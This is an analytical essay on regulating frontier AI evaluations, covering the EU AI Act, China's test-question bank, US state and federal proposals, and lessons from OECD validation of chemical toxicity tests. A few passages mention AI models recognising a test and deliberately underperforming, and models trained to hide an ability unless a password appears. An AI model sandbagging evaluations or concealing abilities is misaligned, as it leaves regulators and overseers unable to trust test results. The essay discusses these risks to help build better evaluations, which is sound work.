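Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The requirements for standardised and state-of-the-art protocols can conflict, because experts need time to agree on a standard, and by then it may no longer be the state of the art. When the duty took effect in August 2025, there was no formal European standard for these evaluations.

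A code of practice fills the gap for now. Independent experts wrote it at the Commission's invitation and finished it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act until a European standard exists. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
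- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The code also covers parts of the method, including elicitation, which must match what a realistic attacker could manage. It leaves the test items and the pass mark largely to the developer, who must define levels of risk and explain which are acceptable. So the code fixes the things that change slowly, but it leaves the developer most of the choice that a sceptic would want to take away.

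Article 92 partly makes up for this. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including the source code. The Act doesn't specify which tests the office should run, so officials can use new ones as soon as they trust them.

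The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear how a dispute over the "state of the art" would go. To fine a developer for weak elicitation, the AI Office would probably have to show that better scaffolding existed when the developer ran the test, that competent evaluators knew about it, and that it would have made a real difference to the score. The developer's staff may know more about all of this than the AI Office does.

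### China's monthly question bank

China has taken a different approach with its standard for generative AI services, which officials use to assess a service before its public launch. The first version came out in February 2024, and the national standards body made it a full national standard in 2025. It deals mainly with what a chatbot tells its users, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and much less with dangerous abilities.

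Under the 2024 text, each company has to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks on an official list, and update it at least once a month. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and the model passes if it gives acceptable answers to 90% of them. So officials set the risks, the size of the test, the pass mark and how often the questions change, and the company writes the questions.

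This is the only one of the AI rules discussed here that sets a deadline for updating test questions. It deals directly with leaked questions, and an inspector can easily check compliance by comparing last month's question bank with this month's. But a company can comply by rewording old questions or adding easy ones. The standard also makes scores look more comparable than they are. With 1,000 questions and a score of 90%, the statistical margin of error is about two percentage points either way, but two companies' banks could easily differ in difficulty by much more. Somebody other than the company would have to check the questions to make sure the test stays hard as well as new.

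### American states and the developer's own framework

American states that regulate the most advanced AI models have mostly let developers design their own tests. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on these models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes the laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

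California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. They must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

A developer that chooses its own tests can replace a saturated one immediately, which no agency could do. But it can drop a demanding test just as quickly, as long as it explains the change afterwards. Penalties for breaking promises may also encourage companies to make vague ones. A promise to run a named test with a stated amount of elicitation gives the state something definite to enforce, while a promise to run "appropriate evaluations" gives it very little, so lawyers will have a reason to prefer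 the vaguer wording.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by government rather than by AI companies. In their letter, the groups call recent voluntary commitments a step forward but argue that such commitments cover only what the companies allow. SB 53 partly addresses this by making a company's commitments binding once it has made them, but it doesn't stop a company from committing to too little.

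Small changes in how these laws define their terms can matter as much as the choice of test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft from June 2026. The state laws count a harm as catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident, but the federal draft has no such limit. A developer under the federal wording might have to test for harm that builds up over many small events, such as a long series of AI-assisted frauds, which would require quite different evaluations.

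### A classified test of cyber capabilities

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

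A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out reading that section as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

Secrecy has advantages for a cyber test. The tasks can't leak into training data unless somebody breaches the system, and they can include weaknesses in government networks that no agency would publish. Officials can also replace tasks between one model and the next, since the order doesn't require them to publish changes or ask for comments. But the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA maintain the process jointly and have to consult several other offices, so updates may be slower than if one agency ran the test alone.

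The drawback of keeping the benchmark classified is that outsiders can't find its mistakes. OpenAI found the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified because it could look at the tasks. If the classified benchmark has similar faults, a developer will learn only whether its model is "covered" and whatever else officials decide to share. As noted earlier, secrecy also may not slow saturation much.

It is hard to tell how voluntary the arrangement still is in practice. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

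### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 there were three serious proposals for federal law on advanced AI, none of them enacted. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations. The proposals differ on who does the testing and on whether a model has to meet a federal standard.

| Bill | Who would run the tests | What a model would have to meet |
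|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (House discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | Safety standards set by government |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (House, revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three bills relies on a fixed list of questions in the statute. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would write and revise the standards, and CAISI would do much of the work. Under the other two bills, the government would design the system and license private verifiers to carry out the tests. A verifier's freedom to choose or update a test would depend heavily on the regulator's rules.

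Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. He instead wants verifiers who compete with one another and are accountable for what happens in the real world. Competition might well produce better tests, but it could also produce more lenient ones, because the developers would be the verifiers' customers.

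The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a different blueprint for federal oversight, questions the idea of building a private industry of assessors from scratch. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading labs to cover. But it also notes that the effectiveness of a requirement to pass a government assessment is limited by CAISI's capacity to carry one out. If the agency can't keep up with every release, either models have to wait or the assessments become less thorough. EU chemical law had a mild version of this problem when the test methods in its regulation fell years behind and companies didn't know which version to follow.

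Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes", while her Republican co-sponsor Celeste Maloy stresses that it gives companies clear rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Whether a law can do both depends on how quickly and clearly the agency can write new rules.

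The bill's timetable is a weakness. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait". At the rate METR currently reports, the length of task that models can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. CAISI could use the time to prepare, but any test it finished in the first few months would probably need replacing before it became mandatory.

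The SAFE AI Act would also give CAISI the unusual power to require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep to them. Enforcing those limits would mean measuring the growth from one model to the next, which current tests do badly for the most capable models. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, is 5 to 66 hours, so a developer accused of breaking a limit could cite the lower end and a regulator the upper end. The draft also allows limits on inputs to development such as computing power, which is much easier to measure.

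Congress shouldn't plan on passing a new bill each time a required test becomes outdated, because even a bill drafted quickly can take months to become law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to formal bill in seven weeks and was introduced on July 23. By December, its sponsor had revised it, and it still wasn't law.

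### Precise rules or open ones

Companies and regulators have good reasons to want a precise rule. A developer that knows which test it will face can run the test during training and fix problems while that is still cheap. Developers with similar models also get similar treatment. If a company skips the test, the regulator only has to prove that the company didn't run it, which is far easier than proving that its testing fell short of the state of the art. A small agency regulating some of the world's richest companies would probably value this advantage most.

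The main argument for open rules is speed, but another is that an AI developer, unlike a chemical company, can train its product to pass a test. This becomes easier the more exactly the law describes the test. A precise rule can therefore make its own test less informative, even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat.

A rule can be precise and still easy to change, however. A company that has to test for skin allergy in the EU can look up the current guideline and its year at any time, and the Commission can change the entry without asking the European Parliament for a new law. This requires a permanent staff, a committee that meets regularly, and an outside body that maintains the methods. A similar arrangement for AI might have the statute name the risks and the agency publish the method, while the agency keeps the test questions private and replaces them on a fixed schedule. The EU,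 China and the United States each have some of these parts, but none has all of them.

Critics of the bills also object, with some reason, that the bills would require tests nobody knows how to do. Anthropic's judgment on whether its model could replace rare weapons experts rested on trials that outside readers found hard to interpret, and no agency has a better test ready. If a law requires a valid evaluation where none exists, companies may just produce paperwork, and people may trust a poor test more than they should because it is official.

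In reply, supporters can point to laws passed before the science was ready. In 2003, EU legislators set deadlines for ending animal tests on cosmetics, although many effects could not yet be tested any other way. The deadlines gave companies a strong reason to fund alternatives, and several non-animal tests for skin allergy later became OECD guidelines. But when the last ban took effect in 2013, there were still no full replacements for animal tests of some of the most difficult effects, including harm to reproduction and harm from long-term exposure. The deadlines seem to have helped mostly where scientists were already close to a replacement.

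A legal duty would probably produce better cyber tests, because these mostly require money and skilled labour. Nobody yet has a dependable way to stop a model from recognising a test and deliberately underperforming, and a deadline may not change that. A bill can still require a test for which no dependable method exists, but it must also specify in advance whether a developer may release a model without a valid result. The German nuclear law in the Kalkar case dealt with the same problem by having the authority refuse the licence.

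## How a new test is validated, and what it is compared with

A rule that bars release without a valid result works only if people agree on what makes a test valid. Toxicologists had no such agreement until 1996, when experts from several countries met in Solna, Sweden, and agreed on common principles. Before then, research groups validated tests as they saw fit and, as Kojima recounts, many tests never reached the OECD or dropped out during its review. The OECD began to expand the principles into practical advice in 1998 and published the *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), usually called Guidance Document 34. The OECD is now revising it, but a new test must still go through the validation it describes before it can become a Test Guideline.

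### From one laboratory's method to an accepted test

Toxicologists validate a test for a particular purpose, so its developer starts by stating what the test measures, how that relates to the harm, and what a regulator would do with the result. The purpose affects how strong the evidence has to be. A quick screen that only picks out substances for further study can be wrong more often than a replacement for an existing test, which has to do at least as well as the old one.

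The developer then writes a protocol covering the materials, the measurements, the statistical analysis and the decision rule, which turns a measurement into a result such as "sensitiser" or "not a sensitiser". The protocol must be public and detailed enough for a laboratory to follow without having run the test before.

At least one outside laboratory tries the protocol on a small scale before anyone pays for a bigger study. Tests that work well for their developers often do worse elsewhere, sometimes for mundane reasons. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* (Jacobs, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on embryonic stem cells that needs the cells to float freely in a dish. American laboratories ordered the dishes from the same supplier under the same order number, but the cells kept sticking to them, probably because the manufacturer sterilised dishes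 for the US market differently. In another study, an experienced laboratory got different results from the others because its staff had been adding a growth-enhancing treatment to their plates that wasn't in the protocol and made the cells less sensitive.

The main study is a ring trial, in which several laboratories run the same protocol on the same substances. Three or four laboratories are often enough. A management team chooses the substances, normally labels them with codes instead of names, and sends every laboratory samples from the same batch. The laboratories receive the information they need to handle a sample, such as its appearance and how to store it, but not its identity. In some trials, each sample comes with a sealed envelope of safety information, which staff may open only in an emergency. Staff must return every envelope after the trial and explain in writing why they opened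 any.

The codes matter because many results require some judgment. Someone who knows that a sample is an allergen may look harder for a reaction, or repeat a run that came out negative.

The management team also decides in advance how much disagreement it will accept. For tests that sort substances into two groups, Jacobs and colleagues give targets of 85% agreement when one laboratory repeats a test and 80% between laboratories. In a trial of a test that uses breast cancer cells to detect hormone effects, the laboratories' results agreed on only 14 of 26 substances in the part that looks for hormone blockers, and the work stopped.

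A reliable test can still give the same wrong answer in every laboratory, so the team also compares the results with reference data, which are existing results from animals or people that it treats as the right answers. The reference substances should range from strongly harmful to harmless and resemble those that regulators will want to test. A test can be dependable for one class of chemicals and useless for another, and the comparison helps to show which substances it suits. Toxicologists call this range the test's applicability domain.

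Finally, an independent panel reviews the evidence. Its members should have had no part in developing or validating the test and should have nothing to gain from the outcome. Without this review, regulators may reject even a carefully planned study. According to Kojima, a study of alternatives to eye tests on rabbits was the largest validation study ever done in Japan and was meticulously planned, but the health ministry did not accept it. The study had covered only cosmetic ingredients and had not been independently reviewed.

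### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Validators mostly describe a yes/no test with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of harmful substances that the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless substances that it clears. A regulator who gets a positive result instead needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged substances that are harmful. This value depends on both the test and how common harmful substances are.

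Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and laboratories use it on 1,000 substances, of which one in ten is harmful:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Cleared | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 270 flagged substances are harmful, so the positive predictive value is one third. A negative result is much more reliable, because 720 of the 730 substances that the test clears are harmless, which gives a negative predictive value of 98.6%.

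The general formula, where p is the share of substances that are harmful, is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

p varies a lot. According to *Analysis of Publically Available Skin Sensitization Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014*, companies reported 21% of the substances they registered in the EU as skin sensitisers. At that rate, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 54%. In the main reference set for Guideline 497, about 80% of the substances are sensitisers, so the positive predictive value would be 95%. Anyone who quotes a predictive value from a validation study without adjusting it for p will therefore overstate how far a regulator can trust a positive result.

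For this reason validators usually report sensitivity and specificity, or their average, called balanced accuracy. These numbers also depend on which substances are in the reference set. They get worse if it contains many substances close to the line between harmful and harmless, so a developer who picked only obvious cases could make almost any test look good.

### Skin allergy: from guinea pigs to mice

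For more than 65 years, toxicologists looked for skin allergens by testing substances on guinea pigs. Laboratory staff exposed the animals to each substance, exposed them again later, and judged by eye whether their skin had turned red. The two most common versions of the test used 20 animals per group and took about a month.

The mouse test, called the local lymph node assay, measures an earlier stage of the allergy. Staff put the substance on the ears of mice and use a radioactive marker to measure how much the immune cells in the nearby lymph nodes multiply. If the cells multiply at least three times as much as in untreated mice, the substance counts as a sensitiser. The result is a number, so it depends less on visual judgement.

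By 1997, regulators already accepted the mouse test as a screen. A positive result was final, but a negative one had to be confirmed in guinea pigs. Scientists from Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Zeneca then asked ICCVAM, the American validation committee, to accept negative results without this confirmation. Using the same test for this new purpose needed stronger evidence, because a missed allergen would no longer get a second check.

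The companies submitted mouse results for 209 chemicals. They also had guinea pig results for 126 of these, and the two tests agreed 86% of the time. They then compared the mouse test with human data, using 39 chemicals that researchers had tested on volunteers and 35 from the kits doctors use to diagnose allergies. The mouse test and the guinea pig tests each agreed with the human results 72% of the time.

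The mouse test disagreed with the guinea pig test it was going to replace on one chemical in seven, but it matched the results in people at least as well as the guinea pig test did. Anyone who treated the older test as the truth would have counted every disagreement as an error in the mouse test.

The evidence on reliability was thinner, coming from three studies, each with at most six chemicals and between three and six laboratories. A panel of 13 experts from universities, industry and government asked for the original data and further analysis, and met in public in September 1998. It unanimously recommended the mouse test as a replacement, with some changes to the procedure. A government working group advised laboratories to keep using guinea pigs for metals and strong irritants, which fell outside the mouse test's applicability domain. Three US agencies announced in October 1999 that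 they accepted the test, and the OECD adopted it as Guideline 429 in April 2002.

### Skin allergy: from mice to combined tests

Casati, Asturiol and colleagues (2022) explain in *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation* that no single non-animal test could replace the mouse test, so researchers tried combining several. An OECD expert group started work on such combinations in early 2018, and the OECD adopted Guideline 497 in June 2021.

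Its simplest rule uses the three tests described earlier, on protein binding, skin cells and immune cells. If two of the three agree, that result is accepted. A result too close to the cut-off doesn't count. In the skin cell test, for example, the cut-off for a positive result is a 1.5-fold rise in a light-producing enzyme, but the experts regard any rise between 1.35-fold and 1.67-fold as borderline. If no two clear results agree, the outcome is "inconclusive" and the company needs other evidence.

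The performance figures are in the OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026). The table leaves out inconclusive results:

| Test | Compared with | Substances | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two out of three | Mouse test | 134 | 82% | 85% |
| Two out of three | Human tests | 55 | 89% | 88% |
| Mouse test | Human tests | 56 | 94% | 22% |

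Leaving out the inconclusive results makes the new method look somewhat more accurate. Of the 168 substances with mouse data, 34 (20%) had inconclusive results. When the expert group classified inconclusive results by which side of the cut-off they fell on, sensitivity against the mouse test dropped to 74%, and the figures against human tests to 83% and 82%.

The mouse test's specificity is very low, at 22%, but that figure comes from only nine substances, two of which the test classified correctly. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%. The new method's 88% is seven correct results out of eight. The human data therefore suggest that the mouse test labels too many harmless substances as allergens and that the combined tests do this less, but a handful of different results would change the percentages a lot.

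The guideline's other two rules add a computer prediction and also estimate how strong an allergen is. They misclassified a fair number of substances, but always into a neighbouring class. Neither classified a strong human allergen as harmless.

### When the reference is wrong

All these percentages are calculated as if the mouse or human result were correct. If that result is wrong for a substance, a new test that gets the substance right is counted as wrong.

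Sources disagree about how reproducible the mouse test is. *Application of Defined Approaches to Assess Skin Sensitization Potency of Isothiazolinone Compounds*, a study of a family of preservatives, says that the three non-animal tests are at least 80% reproducible and that this is higher than for animal tests. The OECD's supporting document acknowledges that earlier analyses found the mouse test's results hard to reproduce. But after the expert group removed poor studies, it found that the remaining studies gave highly reproducible yes/no and potency classifications, except for substances near a dividing line or cases where the experts had overruled the result. For tests on people, the group found 90–100% agreement, based on 14 to 34 chemicals.

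The group called its findings preliminary because few chemicals had repeat tests. Its method also tends to raise agreement, because experts who discard weak studies and settle conflicts by judgment will see more consistent results than a regulator who gets a single new study from a company.

Even after this cleaning, many reference answers remained uncertain. The group classed 31 of the 194 substances with mouse data, and 38 of the 104 with human data, as borderline between a weak allergen and a non-allergen. It had started with 2,277 human tests, going back to the 1950s, but about 73% of the usable results couldn't support even a yes/no classification. Most of these tests used only one dose, which was often too high or too low to be useful. *A database of human predictive patch test data for skin sensitization* suggests that researchers may have kept doses low to avoid giving healthy volunteers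 an allergy.

An unreliable reference limits how good any new test can look. Suppose a yes/no reference test agrees with its own repeat 80% of the time. Assume too that its errors are independent from one run to the next, and that it is wrong equally often, with probability e, about harmful and harmless substances. Two runs agree when both are right or both are wrong:

- Agreement between two runs: (1 − e)² + e² = 0.8
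- Solving for the error rate: e = (1 − √0.6) / 2 ≈ 0.113
- Best possible match with the reference: 1 − e ≈ 0.887

So a perfect new test would agree with this reference only about 89% of the time. If the reference agreed with itself 90% of the time, that figure would be about 95%.

The ceiling can be lower if the reference makes more errors on some substances than on others. If it is always right for 60% of substances and no better than a coin toss for the other 40%, it would still agree with its own repeat 80% of the time, but a perfect test would match it only 80% of the time. Uneven errors are probably closer to the truth than an equal error rate for every substance, since a good deal of the disagreement in the mouse data comes from borderline substances.

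A test that scores above the ceiling is somewhat suspect, because it may reproduce the reference's errors. Developers trained computer models for predicting skin allergy partly on results from mice and guinea pigs. One such model, Derek Nexus, has a balanced accuracy of 82% against the mouse test but only 71% against human data. The two-out-of-three rule does slightly better against human data (88%) than against the mouse test (84%). The human data sets are small, but we would expect this pattern if Derek Nexus reproduced some of the animal tests' errors.

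The hardest dispute of this kind was over fat-soluble chemicals. British and Danish experts found that the non-animal laboratory tests missed more of the mouse test's positives among these chemicals, with sensitivity 17–29% lower than for other chemicals. One explanation was that fat-soluble chemicals don't dissolve well enough to reach the cells, and the other was that the mouse test was wrong. Many of the missed chemicals had poisoned the cells, so those chemicals must have reached them. The mouse test's false positives, judged against human data, also cluster among fat-soluble chemicals, and *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals* argues that the mouse test is less specific for them.

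Human data existed for only 12 such chemicals, too few to settle the matter. As a precaution, the OECD told laboratories not to rely on a negative result from the immune cell test for these chemicals.

### Validating an AI evaluation

AI regulators have no counterpart to Guidance Document 34. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, a position paper (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), observes that regulators in the EU and the United States treat evaluation as essential but don't define what a good one is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks for documented test sets, metrics and tools in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but doesn't specify how much evaluation is enough. The US Food and Drug Administration's approach is closer to that of the toxicologists, because its guidance on using AI in regulatory decisions ties the evidence to the model's intended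 context of use.

The steps of chemical validation have fairly direct equivalents in AI:

| Step | AI equivalent | How often people seem to do it |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | Name the route to harm and the decision that depends on the result | Often, but loosely |
| Fix the protocol | Specify the model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring | In part |
| Repeat the test in one laboratory | The same team runs the evaluation again | Fairly often |
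| Run a ring trial on coded samples | Separate teams test disguised models whose abilities the organisers know | Rarely |
| Compare with a reference | Trials with people, expert baselines, later incidents | Sometimes, on a small scale |
| Define the applicability domain | State which kinds of model and use the test suits | Rarely |
| Get independent review | Outside experts check the tasks, scoring and data before anyone relies on them | Rarely |

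Details of an AI test's protocol can distort its scores. El Filali and Bedar describe how a model can do much worse if the evaluator's prompt is in a different format from the one the model saw in training. With Google's Gemma models, even the handling of a marker at the start of the text can change scores a lot. In tests of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the instructions sometimes leave out a detail that the scoring program expects, such as where to save a file. A capable model can then fail because it didn't guess the missing detail.

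A score may also fail to reflect what the test is meant to measure. ROUGE, a common automatic measure for summaries, counts how many words a model's text shares with a reference text, so a false summary can score well. When people choose the better of two answers, they may prefer the longer or more confident one. An AI model that grades another model's work has its own biases. Repeating the test wouldn't expose these problems, because a second team using the same scoring would get similar numbers.

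Some researchers have begun to check what evaluations measure. Fithian found that the time a task takes people inconsistently predicts its difficulty for AI, and OpenAI found faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified. But both findings came after people were already relying on the tests. Most benchmark papers also leave out even basic statistics.

#### Teams in place of laboratories

National AI institutes have started to run joint tests, which is a step towards a ring trial. Elicitation is the difficult part. Toxicologists get laboratories to agree by making them all follow exactly the same procedure. If AI evaluators likewise fixed the prompts and tools, their results would probably agree well, but they could all be too low, since an attacker is free to use better tools. If each team instead tries as hard as it can to get the best performance, the results will be closer to what an attacker could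 achieve, but they will vary with the team's skill.

Organisers could get round this by running both versions. A fixed protocol would show whether the teams' equipment and scoring give consistent results. In an open round, the organisers would check whether each team could bring out an ability that the organisers already knew the model had. A team that failed to do this should not certify that another model lacks the ability.

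Reporting full scores would also help. Jacobs and colleagues argue that ring trials should compare measurements instead of only yes/no results, because this gets more information out of each substance. A recent trial of a test on fish gill cells used just six chemicals in five laboratories. Measurements also stay useful if regulators later move the cut-off, which AI regulators will probably have to do often.

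#### Models in place of coded samples

The organisers need models with known abilities to serve as the coded samples. They could make several versions of one model, for instance one with extra training in laboratory methods, one with that material removed, and one trained to hide its knowledge unless the prompt contains a password. The teams wouldn't know which version was which. They might recognise the underlying model from its style, but that would do little harm as long as they couldn't tell what result to expect.

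The versions would have to resemble the models regulators worry about, just as reference chemicals have to resemble those on the market. A model trained to hide an ability may be easier to catch than one that started hiding it on its own. Frozen copies of older models would be more natural samples, but weaker than the models regulators most need to test.

Another obstacle is the number of dangerous models needed to validate a test. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that an evaluation flags at least 90% of dangerous models. The evaluation would have to flag 29 dangerous models in a row (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05). If it flagged ten out of ten, the regulator could be 95% confident only that it flags more than about 74% of them. And 29 variants of the same model would count for less than 29 independently developed models, because a test that works on one variant would tend to work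 on the others.

The organisers need harmless models as well. If one new model in ten were dangerous and an evaluation had the sensitivity and specificity of the earlier example, a regulator who acted on every positive result would hold back two harmless models for each dangerous one, and would still let through one in ten of the dangerous models. Developers would notice the delays, but a missed dangerous model might go unnoticed for months.

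#### What to compare an AI result with

Toxicologists would ideally compare every test with effects in people, and AI evaluators can sometimes do so directly. In a controlled trial, some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference shows how much the model helps. Such a trial is the best available reference for questions such as whether a model helps novices, but it is slow, expensive and usually small. One scenario in Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2, for example, had only 16 participants. Thirteen said they had needed the model to finish in time, but the true share among similar people could plausibly be from 54% to 96%, and participants may also have misjudged how much they needed the help.

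The ceiling calculated above also applies here. If two trials of the same model would reach the same yes/no verdict only 80% of the time, even a perfect set of written questions would match a single trial's verdict at most about 89% of the time. A developer could cite the mismatch as proof that the questions were useless, or a critic could use it to dismiss the trial. Repeating a few trials would show how much of the mismatch was noise, but would be expensive.

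Expert baselines are cheaper, but they only show how a model's score compares with that of experts. The UK AI Security Institute's human score on its biology questions, for example, can't show whether a model that beats it would help anyone make a pathogen. To find that out, researchers would have to compare scores on the questions with results in practical trials for several models of different ability.

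Later incidents seem the most convincing reference for a new test because they involve real harm, but the data on them have gaps. The OECD lists poisonings and accidents at work among the sources of human data for chemicals. It also notes that people rarely record what happened with chemicals that caused no harm, so validators can't work out how often a test raises a false alarm. AI incident reports have the same gap. If nobody has misused a model, the reports also don't show whether it lacks the ability, its safeguards worked, or nobody with bad intentions has tried.

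## How long validation takes and how it can be shortened

If AI regulators copied all the steps of chemical validation, validating an evaluation would take as long as validating a chemical test. Davenport, Curtis‐Jackson and colleagues (2022) write in *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century* that adopting an OECD Test Guideline takes two years or more, even when no further experiments are needed. The whole process, from idea to guideline, often takes more than ten years, so the science in a "new" guideline can be over a decade old when the OECD publishes it.

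### From first idea to guideline

The path to an OECD guideline starts when someone identifies a need and a laboratory shows that a method could meet it. Several laboratories then validate the method, with a ring trial as the last step, and the OECD's members decide whether to accept it. Only a member country, the European Commission or the OECD's secretariat can propose a guideline, so a method's inventor has to persuade one of them to do so. The national coordinators discuss new proposals once a year.

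The table shows how five tests fared. The dates for the first three come from Jacobs and colleagues. The dates for the breast cancer cell test come from *International harmonization of test method validation* (Harrill, 2025), a slide presentation by a toxicologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

| Test | Work in the laboratories | Outcome at the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of protein binding (skin allergy) | Three years, including adoption | Adopted |
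| Skin cell test (skin allergy) | Ring trial of under a year, ending in early 2010 | Adopted in 2015 |
| Fish gill cells (harm to fish) | Under two years, 2015–2016 | Adopted in 2021 |
| Breast cancer cells (hormone effects) | 2004–2011, at a cost of over $4 million | None; laboratories' results didn't agree |
| Cell transformation (cancer) | Validated | Not adopted as a guideline in 2014 |

The skin cell and fish gill tests took about five years to be adopted after the laboratory work ended. The protein-binding test was much quicker, probably in part because it was a variation on a test the OECD had already approved. Jacobs and colleagues say that delays often arise at the start, when developers send other laboratories a test they haven't finished optimising.

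Funding is another cause of delay. EU research programmes have spent nearly €1.5 billion on developing alternatives to animal tests over the past 20 years, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), but very few of the methods have become regulatory tests. Academic researchers build careers by publishing new findings, which repeating one experiment in four laboratories rarely produces. The OECD estimates that a simple validation costs €200,000–500,000. Even at €500,000 each, €1.5 billion would have paid for 3,000 validations, so the problem seems to be what funders choose to pay for more than a lack of money. Harrill also mentions staff leaving, the loss of instruments, and difficulty shipping chemicals across borders.

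The last step requires all the national coordinators to agree. The European Commission complains that member countries can delay or block a method with little transparency or accountability.

A validated test can still fail at this step, as the cell transformation tests did. In these tests, laboratory staff expose cells to a substance and check whether the cells begin to grow like cancer cells. Supporters hoped the tests could help find substances that cause cancer without damaging DNA directly. Jacobs, Colacci and colleagues (2020), in *Chemical carcinogen safety testing*, recount that the national coordinators declined to make them guidelines in 2014, concerned that people didn't sufficiently recognise that no single test could predict this kind of cancer. The OECD published the methods as guidance documents instead, and the coordinators asked for a plan for combining several tests. A steering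 group took almost two years to write a discussion paper, and the expert group that followed didn't agree on how to define the problem until 2018. When the expert group published its framework in 2020, it still had more than 100 candidate tests to assess.

AI regulators could easily end up in the same position. Several teams might get identical results from a test of whether a model tries to evade human control, but governments might still disagree about what those results predict.

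### The same delay in AI

At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a two-year adoption process would span about 6.7 doublings (24 / 3.6), which gives the hundredfold increase mentioned earlier. If the best models could complete 27-hour tasks when the process began, they could complete 2,700-hour tasks when it ended, more than a year of full-time work for a person. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has measured tasks that long and the rate could rise or fall. Over ten years, the same calculation gives a factor of ten billion, which is meaningless.

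The extrapolation is more useful over shorter periods:

| Time between finishing a test and requiring it | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | 100 times |
| 3 years | 1,000 times |

A test with tasks ten times as long as the best model can complete therefore lasts about a year. If validation takes three months, the test can be used for about nine months, but if it takes a year, models will have caught up by the time the test becomes compulsory. The protein-binding test took three years to validate, which is fast for a chemical test. An AI test that took that long would need tasks a thousand times as long as the best model could complete at the start, just to last until validation ended.

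AI evaluators could do some of the work much faster than toxicologists. Several teams can run the same automated evaluation within days, without shipping living cells between laboratories. Trials with people would still take months, though, and governments wouldn't necessarily agree on AI evaluations any faster than on toxicology tests. Since agreement and review took longer than the experiments in two of the chemical cases, an AI regulator would probably save the most time by speeding up those two steps.

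### Shortcuts and what they give up

A new test can be validated faster by checking it against a similar one that the OECD has already approved. The approved test comes with a performance standard, which consists of the features that any test of this type must have, a minimum list of reference chemicals, and the accuracy and reliability to aim for (OECD, *Report on the WNT Workshop how to prepare the Test Guidelines Programme*, 2023). The developer of the new test, called a "me-too" test, runs it on the listed chemicals and shows that the results are accurate and reliable enough, without having to establish again that this type of test predicts the harm.

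However, a me-too test may inherit mistakes from the original validation. The method also works best for tests that use the same technology. Some national coordinators worried, in comments before the workshop, that a developer could tune a test to the listed chemicals. Jacobs and colleagues describe a me-too study of a lab-grown skin model in which shipments across the Atlantic arrived at least a day late. The laboratories had not been told to reject late shipments, so they used the skin and got less consistent results.

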